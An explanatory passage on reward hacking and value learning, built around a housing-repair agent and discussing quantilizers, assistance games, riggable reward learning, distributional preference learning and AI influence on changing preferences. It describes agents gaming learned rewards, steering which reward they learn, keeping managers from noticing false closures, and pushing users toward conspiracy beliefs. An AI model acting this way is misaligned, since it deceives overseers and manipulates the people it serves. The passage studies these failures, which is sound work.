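Another way to limit the damage is to restrict how far the agent departs from behaviour people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the learned and true rewards are correlated in the situations a reference policy visits, and penalises the agent for visiting a different mix of situations and actions from that policy. The penalty provably improves the true reward, and in the paper's experiments it worked better than penalising only differences in the choice of actions.

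Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this assumption with worst-case choice. Their agent considers every reward function that has a correlation of r with the learned one under the reference policy. To avoid the problem of arbitrary constants, all the functions have the same average and spread under that policy. The smallest improvement a new policy could bring, in standard deviations of the true reward, is then

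rE − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E²),

where E is the policy's average learned reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's, and χ² measures how much its mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's.

For the repair agent, suppose that 1% of past cases were false closures, 9% were same-day repairs, and 90% were ordinary repairs with learned and true rewards of 0.5. The correlation between the learned and true rewards is then about 0.68. Converted back into units of reward, the formula's worst case is −0.53 for always closing requests and +0.13 for always sending a plumber the same day. The agent would therefore prefer to send the plumber, even though the learned reward function scores closing higher. Closing has the lower worst case because it is so rare in the past cases that they provide little evidence of its true value.

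If the designers assumed a correlation of 0.3, the worst case for same-day repairs would fall to about −0.04. The agent would then have no guarantee that switching to same-day repairs would improve on its past behaviour, even though they are worth much more. Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in their experiments and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for managing blood glucose. Their agents had better worst-case rewards than agents trained with the earlier penalty, and their true rewards remained competitive.

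Restricting the set to weighted sums of known features excluded some far-fetched reward functions and made the agent less conservative. This advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features that the designers had left out. With or without the restriction, the guarantee covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes shows. If that policy never does something, the data put no limit on how bad it might be.

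### Sampling instead of maximising

A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more directly. It ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by their estimated value, keeps the top fraction f, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. The table shows what would happen if the repair agent did this with the past cases.

| Share the agent samples from | Chance of a false closure | Expected true value |
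|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 100% | 0 |
| Top 2% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Top 10% | 10% | 0.81 |
| Top 50% | 2% | 0.56 |
| All past cases | 1% | 0.53 |

Sampling from the top tenth gives most of the benefit of same-day repairs, even though the agent has no information that the false closures are worthless. In practice, the designers can't use such a table to find the best share, because calculating the last column requires the true values.

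Even without those values, the method guarantees a limit on hidden harm. Keeping a share f of the distribution can make an action at most 1/f times as likely as before, so it can raise the expected amount of any hidden harm by at most the same factor. If one past case in 10,000 caused a flood that did 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm was 0.1 units per case, and sampling from the top tenth could raise it to at most 1 unit. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since no response can become more than n times as likely.

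This helps only if the trusted distribution is already safe enough. A tenfold increase may be acceptable for a one-in-a-million risk but not for a 5% risk. The risk can also grow quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Using the top tenth at each of three steps could make a harmful sequence up to 1,000 times as likely. Quantilizing whole sequences instead limits the increase to a factor of 10, but requires a trusted distribution of sequences.

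The agent will also rarely use good methods that are rare in past cases. If one way of scheduling plumbers would halve the waiting time but appears in only one past case in a million, an agent that samples from the top tenth will use it at most once in 100,000 cases, whereas a maximiser would use it every time if the learned reward function valued it correctly.

### Asking the supervisor

In an assistance game, the agent can seek more information about the reward function, whereas so far it has had to decide with what it already has. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A person and an AI agent share a reward function that only the person knows. The agent treats the person's actions as evidence about that function, and it gains from learning more because its success depends on the person's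 true reward.

Suppose the repair agent can replace a tenant's old kitchen. There is a 0.6 probability that he wants this, which would make it worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that he is attached to the old one, which would make it worth −20. Acting without asking has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

Leaving the kitchen alone is worth 0. The agent can also ask him, which subtracts 1 for the time and trouble. If he is a reliable supervisor, the agent goes ahead only in the good case, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. The agent therefore asks, without needing a separate rule for asking.

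Now suppose that he wrongly approves bad cases with probability q, perhaps because he agreed before he had seen the plans. If the agent always acts on his approval, asking is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × q − 1 = 5 − 8q.

At q = 0.25 asking is worth 3, and above q = 0.625 it is worth less than leaving the kitchen alone. An agent that knows q can ask someone else or do nothing instead. An agent that believes q is 0 when it is 0.7 expects to gain 5 from asking but loses 0.6 on average. The assistance game gives the agent a reason to ask, but the agent still needs a correct model of the supervisor to interpret the answer.

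The agent's reason to ask also disappears as it becomes more confident. Let p be the probability that the tenant wants the new kitchen. Acting at once is worth 30p − 20, and asking a reliable supervisor is worth 10p − 1, so the agent stops asking once p is above 0.95. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if it reached 95% by misreading the tenant's silence as enthusiasm, it will stop asking when his answer would be most useful. Designers could reduce the penalty for asking or make the agent remain less certain, but people would then have to answer more questions. A tenant who gets ten questions a day may start approving everything, which raises q.

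### Steering what the system will learn

The agent in this calculation can't affect the tenant's answer, but a real agent might, by choosing when to ask, how to word the question and whom in the household to approach. In an ideal assistance game, it would gain nothing by seeking a convenient answer, because the answer wouldn't change the tenant's true reward. But if a designer defines the goal as whatever reward function the learning process eventually produces, the agent can gain by steering that process towards one that is easy to satisfy.

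*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same time. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Becoming a banker has a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and becoming a doctor has a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child gets the higher reward by asking the mother.

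This remains true even if asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child then ends with 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 1 for asking the father. The child accepts a guaranteed loss of 1 under either reward function in order to be judged by the one that is easier to satisfy.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's choices can't change the reward function that it expects to learn on average. Let h be a complete history of actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after that history. The process is unriggable if

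Σₕ P(h | π) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. The child's process fails this test, because asking the mother always produces the banker function and asking the father always produces the doctor function.

If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process becomes unriggable, because asking either parent produces each reward function half the time. But the child can still influence the result. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent the child asks.

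A chess example shows how much harm this can do. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays White or Black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that its goal is for the other side to win. White's victory is the goal half the time whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then plays to lose.

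A stronger condition rules this out. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the probability of each reward function, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum is over the possible environments μ. The child's process with independent parents fails this test. Once the mother has said "banker", the process is certain of the banker function, so that function must have a probability of 1 in every world where she would say it. By the same reasoning, the doctor function must have a probability of 1 in every world where the father would say "doctor". Both can't be true in a world where the parents disagree. If they always agree, the conflict never arises and the process is uninfluenceable.

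Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for any unriggable process one can construct an uninfluenceable process with the same average reward function after each history. Both processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the uninfluenceable one may use different reward functions. In the parents example, one of these is 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function, which neither parent recommended.

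### Learning what someone would have said

Basing any learning process on what would have happened under a fixed policy makes it uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward function that somebody will write in an envelope within an hour. The agent can write an easy one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the function that somebody would have written if the agent had never been turned on, what it writes is no longer evidence of what it should do.

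They tested the idea in a small grid where an agent could collect money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step cost 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went straight to her, which they treated as the correct reward. The standard agent adopted the answer of the first parent it visited. If it visited neither, its reward function was an equal mixture of the banker and doctor reward functions.

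| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Value by its own measure | True value | True value for the counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer, and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

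In the first two cases, the agent already knows what the parents will say. In the first, it still walks to the mother, because the banker reward function becomes its goal only once it hears her answer. In the second, it avoids both parents, because hearing the answer it expects would leave it with a less rewarding goal. The counterfactual agent has no reason to seek out the mother or avoid the parents.

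If a learning process is unriggable, an agent that maximises its value never accepts a loss that is certain under every reward function it might learn. If the process is uninfluenceable, the agent also has to find out which reward function counts, which its actions can't change.

A learning process can meet both conditions and still have the wrong target. A process that adopts the opposite of the mother's advice is as uninfluenceable as one that follows it, and so is a process that never learns anything. The housing association could base its reward function entirely on the managers' ratings from before it installed the agent. The agent could not alter those ratings, but they would still be high for requests closed without a repair. Replacing the managers' ratings with the tenants' would remove that error only if the tenants' answers were a good guide to what they wanted.

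Uninfluenceable learning can also make such an error harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent's actions can affect what those people do. To avoid this, the designers have to decide in advance which facts count as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean. If the managers later notice the false closures, a process that depends only on the old ratings cannot use what they found. But letting them revise the ratings gives the agent a reason to keep them from noticing.

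## Values that differ between people or change over time

The housing association could replace its managers' ratings with the tenants', but the tenants may not all want the same thing. Suppose it can afford one improvement, and an AI agent has to learn from the tenants' comparisons which one to choose. Sixty per cent of the tenants prefer a roof garden to a lift, but only by 1 unit of value. The other 40% have trouble with the stairs and prefer the lift by 10 units. All of them understand both options and report their preferences correctly.

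With β = 1, the comparison model scores the garden higher than the lift by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. But the average difference in value between the garden and the lift is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4,

which favours the lift. Collecting more votes would only measure the 60% more precisely.

### What pooled comparisons hide

The tenants' trouble with the stairs is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls hidden context, which is anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model. The paper's example is an AI assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from poorer families. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority and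 badly hurts the students who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average, over all the options b it could face, of

p(a, b),

the share of comparisons in which people choose a over b. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options compared equally often.

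This follows from how the comparison model is fitted to data. If we ignore any penalty for large scores, the best fit makes each option's predicted wins, summed over its opponents, equal its actual wins. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins.

With only two options, the Borda count agrees with the majority, but it may not once the association adds a third, such as a bicycle shed.

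| Share of tenants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Garden | Lift | Shed |
| 40% | Lift | Shed | Garden |

The garden still beats both the lift and the shed 60% of the time, so its average is 60%. The lift beats the garden 40% of the time and the shed every time, for an average of 70%. The shed averages 20%. Preference learning now ranks the lift first, although no tenant has changed their mind about the lift or the garden, and nobody wants the shed most.

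The garden's supporters could make it win by lying. If they all claimed to prefer the shed to the lift, the lift's average would fall to 40% and the shed's would rise to 50%, leaving the garden first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count is known to reward this kind of lying, so people who give feedback to an AI system may have a reason to misstate what they want.

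An option's Borda count can also be written as the average, over people, of the share of options each person ranks below it. A tenant who would gain 10 units from the lift therefore has the same influence as one who would gain 1,000, as long as both rank it first. This protects the group from a few people with extreme preferences, but it also prevents the system from giving extra weight to someone who is unable to leave the building.

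Preference learning ranks options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every option. Random noise might meet this condition, but the tenants' deviations don't, because the tenants disagree much more about the lift than about the shed. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. For example, if the second group preferred the lift by 0.5 instead of 10, every vote would stay the same, but the garden would have the higher average value, by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4.

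### A distribution in place of a single score

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a distribution of values instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. It predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Another version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced values. A wide distribution can warn the designers that people disagree about an option, or that they judged it by different standards.

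To test this, the researchers used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot responses and others the more harmless one. They combined the two sets of labels without recording which standard each rater had used. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in value that the responses themselves explain, with the rest attributed to hidden context. For the version with a mean and standard deviation, r² was 0.89 with only helpfulness labels and 0.77 with only harmlessness labels, but 0.53 with both, showing that the method had detected the missing context.

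The distributions also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful response. The next table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Labels used | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed about helpfulness |
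|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, using a low value | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The "low value" in the last row is the 1st percentile of the distribution. Using it helps because a detailed answer to a harmful request scores well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so its distribution is wide, which pulls its 1st percentile down. Using the mean instead gave a worse result than the standard model, so the benefit came from using the low value.

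That rule is a choice about whose objections count. If 2% of the tenants strongly disliked the noise of a lift, a system that used only the lowest 1% of values could reject the lift however much the other tenants gained. Fitting distributions to comparisons can also rank the options wrongly by average value. Given only the votes on the garden and the lift, the version with a mean and standard deviation can predict the garden's 60% share only by giving the garden the higher mean, although the lift has the higher average value.

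### Whether there is anything to find

So far, we have assumed that each tenant has a definite set of values, and that votes don't contain enough information about it. Saarinen, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2024 that human values have no ground truth at all, starting from how much they depend on context. For instance, it is usually fine to leave a party early, but probably not if it is your sister's bachelorette party. For any rule about when to apply a value, a new situation could arise in which people would want an exception, so he doubts that there is one unchanging set of values for an AI system to learn.

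Saarinen thinks that adding a model of human error doesn't answer this. A system that treats people as Boltzmann-rational allows for their mistakes but still assumes an ultimate reward function. He is nevertheless hopeful about alignment, because people manage to behave well without having worked out a complete system of ethics. He looks for procedures that could choose a suitable value or action in each situation, improve over time and never treat any set of values as final. The three candidates he considers come from work on comparing people's utilities, on choosing when one's values change, and on learning norms.

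### Agreeing on a scale

The claim that 40% of the tenants prefer the lift by 10 units assumes that a unit is the same size for every tenant. But even choices between gambles determine a tenant's values only up to a scale, which can be chosen separately for each tenant. If we divided those tenants' numbers by 20, their choices would stay the same, but the average would favour the garden. Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparison of utility.

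Narens and Skyrms (2018), in *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, suggest that people solve it by convention. Suppose that Ana wants the lift and Ben wants the garden. Each of them estimates how much is at stake for Ana relative to Ben:

(value of Ana's best outcome − value of her worst) / (value of Ben's best outcome − value of his worst)

This ratio is called a tradeoff constant. Ana estimates it at 4, so she thinks she has four times as much at stake as Ben. Ben estimates it at 0.5, so he thinks she has half as much at stake as he does. They adjust one or both estimates to bring them closer, until they match. They can then convert their utilities to a common scale and choose the option with the higher total.

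Suppose that each time Ana gives way she halves her estimate, and each time Ben gives way he doubles his.

| Times Ana gives way | Times Ben gives way | Agreed constant | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | Lift |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | Garden |

Narens and Skyrms prove that people reach agreement under a large class of adjustment rules, but describe the agreement as an arbitrary convention rather than a truth that existed beforehand. The agreed constant depends on Ana's and Ben's first estimates and on who gave way more often. If Ben is stubborn, or if he exaggerated his first estimate, he is more likely to get his garden.

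Narens and Skyrms add that people may come to regard such a convention as an objective truth. A value-learning system could make the same mistake. If Ana and Ben applied their constant to every later decision, their labels would be consistent and easy to predict, but the system could not tell from them that a different constant could have worked just as well.

Narens and Skyrms (2020) argue in *The pursuit of happiness* that interpersonal comparison by convention is enough for a meaningful form of utilitarianism that can coordinate a group. It may be enough for two neighbours who have to share a budget. But the method doesn't justify the starting estimates or the rule for giving way. It also considers only the people who take part, and Saarinen points out that two people could use it to agree on robbing a bank.

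A common scale would not remove every conflict, because people's principles can also conflict with one another. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, discusses proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy several principles that most people find compelling. One of them goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a population of very happy people. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make things worse.
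2. Give everybody the same level of welfare, only slightly above the lowest. If enough people were added, the more equal population is at least as good.
3. Make everybody slightly happier, but leave their lives barely worth living. This is better.
4. But the original population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.

The first three steps imply that the last population is better than the original, but the fourth contradicts this. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people's choices doesn't help, because any system that ranks every pair of outcomes must violate at least one of the principles, whoever supplied the labels.

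Eckersley suggests letting the system leave some pairs unranked or assign probabilities to the possible rankings. At least two of the steps must stay undecided, because if only one did, the others would together determine its answer. The system then has to decide what to do when it can't rank its options. It could ask a person, do nothing or look for an option that is clearly better, but Eckersley concedes that none of the possible responses is ideal.

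### Past, present and future selves

One person's values at different times can conflict much as different people's values do. In his 2019 book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group and using a weighted combination of their attitudes.

Suppose Carla has spent 15 years building a bakery and now has an offer to sell it. She used to care about little else, but she is tired and expects to value free time in the future.

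| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bakery | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| Sell it | 1 | 6 | 8 |

If the three selves have equal weight, keeping the bakery scores 5.7 and selling it 5, so she should keep it. If the past self has a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.4 each, the scores are

keep: 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 4.8

sell: 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.8

and she should sell.

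Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing the weights but no fixed rule. A past self should count for more if it made sacrifices for its goals, as Carla did when she got up at four every morning. A future self should count for more if it shares more of the present self's beliefs, hopes and values, so next year's Carla should usually count for more than the Carla of 20 years from now. Two people could accept both considerations and still choose different weights, and either set of weights in the example seems defensible.

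Her selves may also disagree about facts. Suppose one self thinks the bakery has an 80% chance of doing well and values success at 10, while another thinks the chance is 20% and values success at 0. If both value failure at 0, their expected values are 8 and 0, which average 4. Averaging their beliefs and values separately gives a 50% chance of something worth 5, or 2.5. If selling is worth 3, she should sell under the second method but not under the first. Pettigrew combines beliefs and values separately, although he recognises that the result can then depend on how finely one divides the possible outcomes.

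The table rests on two assumptions. The first is that the three selves' numbers are on the same scale, which brings back Ana and Ben's problem within a single life. The second is that the future self is fixed, although Carla might become someone who is glad of her choice whether she sells or stays. Saarinen objects that the method puts no limits on what the future self values. If somebody expects to become authoritarian, the method gives weight to authoritarian values today.

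### Judges that select other judges

The third proposal comes from Abram Demski, an alignment researcher who wants AI systems to learn norms in the way that people do, without a final list of axioms. His model applies quantilizing, or sampling from the top of a trusted distribution, to AI systems that answer questions and can judge one another:

1. People choose a task and write down several distributions of systems that they expect to do it acceptably. For each distribution, they also provide a function that scores the systems.
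2. From each distribution, keep the systems with the highest scores, such as the top 10%.
3. Pair up the resulting distributions and draw one system at random from each. Ask one of the two to propose a new distribution of acceptable systems, and ask the other for a new scoring function.
4. Apply the new function to the new distribution, and again keep the top share.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the new distributions until another round no longer changes them.

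If each round selects better judges than the last, the final systems should do the task better than the people who started the process could have specified. The standard for "better" can also change, since the systems propose new scoring functions. People argue about values, how to weigh them, and how to choose rules for weighing them, and this could continue forever. Saarinen interprets the end of Demski's process as the level at which further justification makes no meaningful difference.

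He finds this the most promising of the three proposals because it has a way to improve and can always run for another round. He also calls it abstract and hard to implement.

Its weakness is that a distribution can be stable without being good. Suppose every system in it recommends whatever the majority wants and gives the highest scores to systems that do the same. The next round will reproduce the distribution, so the process will stop and choose the garden. A distribution of systems that maximise average value and give high scores to systems like themselves is equally stable, and it leads to the lift if the systems accept the tenants' units. The outcome depends on the distributions and scoring functions that people wrote in the first step, which the procedure doesn't justify.

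### Preferences that an AI system can change

Pettigrew's method requires Carla to predict her future self, but an AI system that works with her every day could influence who she becomes. An agent may steer what it learns about a person's goals, as in the earlier example of the two parents, and it may also change the goals themselves.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model changing values by giving a person a different reward function R_θ for each cognitive state θ. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change both the outside world and θ. If no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, somebody has to decide which one to use to evaluate the agent.

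In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He gives this a reward of −100 at first, but +100 once he is a conspiracy theorist. Suppose the system acts three times and that doing nothing is worth 0 to Bob as he is now. The table compares showing him conspiracy theories every time with doing nothing.

| Who judges each step | Always show them | Do nothing | Best policy |
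|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob as he is at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | Show them |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 | 0 | Show them |

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods make this choice implicitly. Learning a reward function once and then optimising it resembles the first row. A recommender system that maximises clicks over time resembles the second, because each click depends on the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF for language models can resemble the third, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

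Judging by Bob's initial preferences gives the answer most people would want here, but it gives a bad one if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences. The system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later stopped believing them by chance, it would try to convert him back.

An agent that acts on a person's initial preferences can also change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant encourages him until he succeeds. He then finds that he dislikes being a poet, but the assistant keeps pushing him because it still acts on his original preferences.

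Shortening the agent's planning horizon helps in some cases. In Bob's case, an agent that looked only one step ahead and used his current preferences would count the −100 and leave him alone. But a short horizon can also make an agent overlook the later harm of influencing someone. A recommender that looks one step ahead may choose clickbait to get an immediate click, without accounting for the user's later loss of trust as it would with a longer horizon.

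Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One judges each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the AI system. This allows for natural changes of mind but gives the system no credit for helping someone improve on them, as a therapist or teacher might. The most cautious objective accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person could have. A reminder to take medicine might pass that test, but in Bob's case only doing nothing does. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

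These results assume that the system already knows every reward function the person could have and exactly how its actions would change them, so better labels would not help. Suppose instead that Bob hates the thought of exercise, but would love it after one session and be glad somebody had pushed him into it. The table would be the same, yet many people would now side with the later Bob. The reward functions and probabilities don't determine which Bob should decide, so we need a view about which kinds of influence are legitimate.

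Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People often help friends whose preferences are changing, in ways everybody finds acceptable, without a theory of what would be optimal.

### What people would want after reflection

Another possible judge is an idealized version of Bob. On this view, what is valuable for somebody depends on what they would want under better conditions, such as having more information, reasoning more clearly and being free from bias. Carroll and colleagues cite two versions: the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 description of an ideal observer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 suggestion to use the preferences people would have if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be.

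This explains how people can be wrong about what they should want. Suppose Ana wants a lift because she believes her illness will soon keep her from climbing stairs, but her doctor has confused her results with another patient's. With the right results, she would prefer the garden. The same approach can deal with some inconsistencies. If Ben prefers the garden to the lift, the lift to the shed and the shed to the garden, he would probably give up one of these preferences once he noticed that they form a circle.

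The approach works best when somebody already has clear goals and is only mistaken about how to achieve them. It is harder to apply when reflection has to produce the goals. Suppose Ben isn't mistaken about any fact, and he spends a month either helping a neighbour up and down the stairs or growing vegetables with the building's children. Either experience would teach him something true and make it more vivid, but he would want the lift after helping the neighbour and the garden after growing vegetables. Giving him both experiences might not settle which he wants, because his conclusion could depend on which came first, as in the earlier example of reading Singer and Yudkowsky.

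If Ben were estimating the cost of the lift, we could test which way of reflecting led to better estimates. Here the outcome of reflection is supposed to determine what is valuable for him, so there is no separate answer to check it against. The present Ben could choose the procedure, but his choice may come from the same biases that reflection was meant to remove. Letting the idealised Ben choose is circular, because we need a procedure to find out who he is.

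It is also hard to distinguish reflection from manipulation. One test is whether the persuasion would have worked regardless of its content. If a speaker could have talked someone into anything, we learn little from their new opinion. But this test would also flag people's attachment to their home town, since they would have loved another town if they had grown up there, and few would call that brainwashing. The test can also miss what seems like manipulation, as when a novel with no false statements makes a generous reader selfish, and only its particular content could have done so.

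More reflection may not make the answer easier to trust. A version of Ben that knew every relevant fact would need a mind far larger than a human one, and it might want something he can't understand. It could correctly tell him that he would agree if he understood, but he could say the same of the novel.

These objections show only that the choice of procedure can matter. If every reasonable way of reflecting led Ben to support the lift, he could accept the result without deciding which way was best. Nobody knows how often this would happen. Where it did, the idealised answer would be hidden in the sense used earlier, and people could learn about it by giving feedback under better conditions. Even then, Carroll and colleagues warn that an agent pursuing a person's best possible reward function might change that person's values, as the assistant changed Derek's.

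### The case for a fixed target

Someone who believes that values have a ground truth can accept nearly everything Saarinen says about context. A fixed reward function can take the whole situation as its input, including whose party it is, so it can allow leaving most parties early and still give a low score to leaving a sister's bachelorette party. The function can also be unknown, or too complicated for anyone to write down, and people who disagree about single rules may still agree about most complete situations. Saarinen's example is a reason to use richer functions, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to learn.

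The same reply works less well for changing preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that a function of the complete history could represent any overall standard, including one that accounts for how a person's preferences changed, but there are many such functions. One scores each step by Bob's preferences at that moment, and another scores every step by his preferences at the start. Both are fixed functions of the full history, yet they lead to opposite policies. Adding Bob's cognitive state to the input lets a function represent either standard, but it doesn't determine which standard is correct.

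A defender could answer that one of the standards is correct but we don't know which. Disagreement and uncertainty can't rule this out. *Learning values, or defining them?*, a post on the website GreaterWrong, compares two questions that nobody can settle completely. One is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars. The other is who really won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina, in which the referee allowed a goal that Diego Maradona had scored with his hand. We may never search all of space, but there either is a teapot or there isn't. We already know every relevant fact about the match. Argentina officially won, and whether that was a proper victory depends on how we define one.

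A moral realist, who believes there are facts about value independent of anyone's opinion, would compare the choice between the garden and the lift to the teapot. Someone who thinks the target is undetermined would compare it to the match. The tenants' votes can't settle which view is right, because the tenants could disagree even if there were a fact that some of them had missed, and any agreement could be a convention like Ana and Ben's.

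The post argues that designers should think about the procedure even if the realist is right. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true reward function, so nobody can measure whether a procedure is getting closer to it. A designer who assumes that the procedure estimates something real will tend to respond to a bad result by making the procedure more rational. The post recommends asking instead whether the procedure is a good definition of human values.

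A procedure can define a value and still be open to criticism, because a definition can be unsuitable for its purpose without being false. This answers an objection a realist might raise, that a definition can't be wrong, whereas people criticise such procedures all the time. If Ana gave way three times because she was exhausted, for example, most of us would say that the agreed constant was unfair to her. If the official result defines victory, a team can win by breaking a rule when the referee isn't looking, which may be fine for a tournament. If the tenants' comparisons define their wishes, a bicycle shed that is nobody's first choice can determine who gets a lift, and the association has to judge whether that is acceptable in a building where 40% of the tenants have trouble with the stairs.
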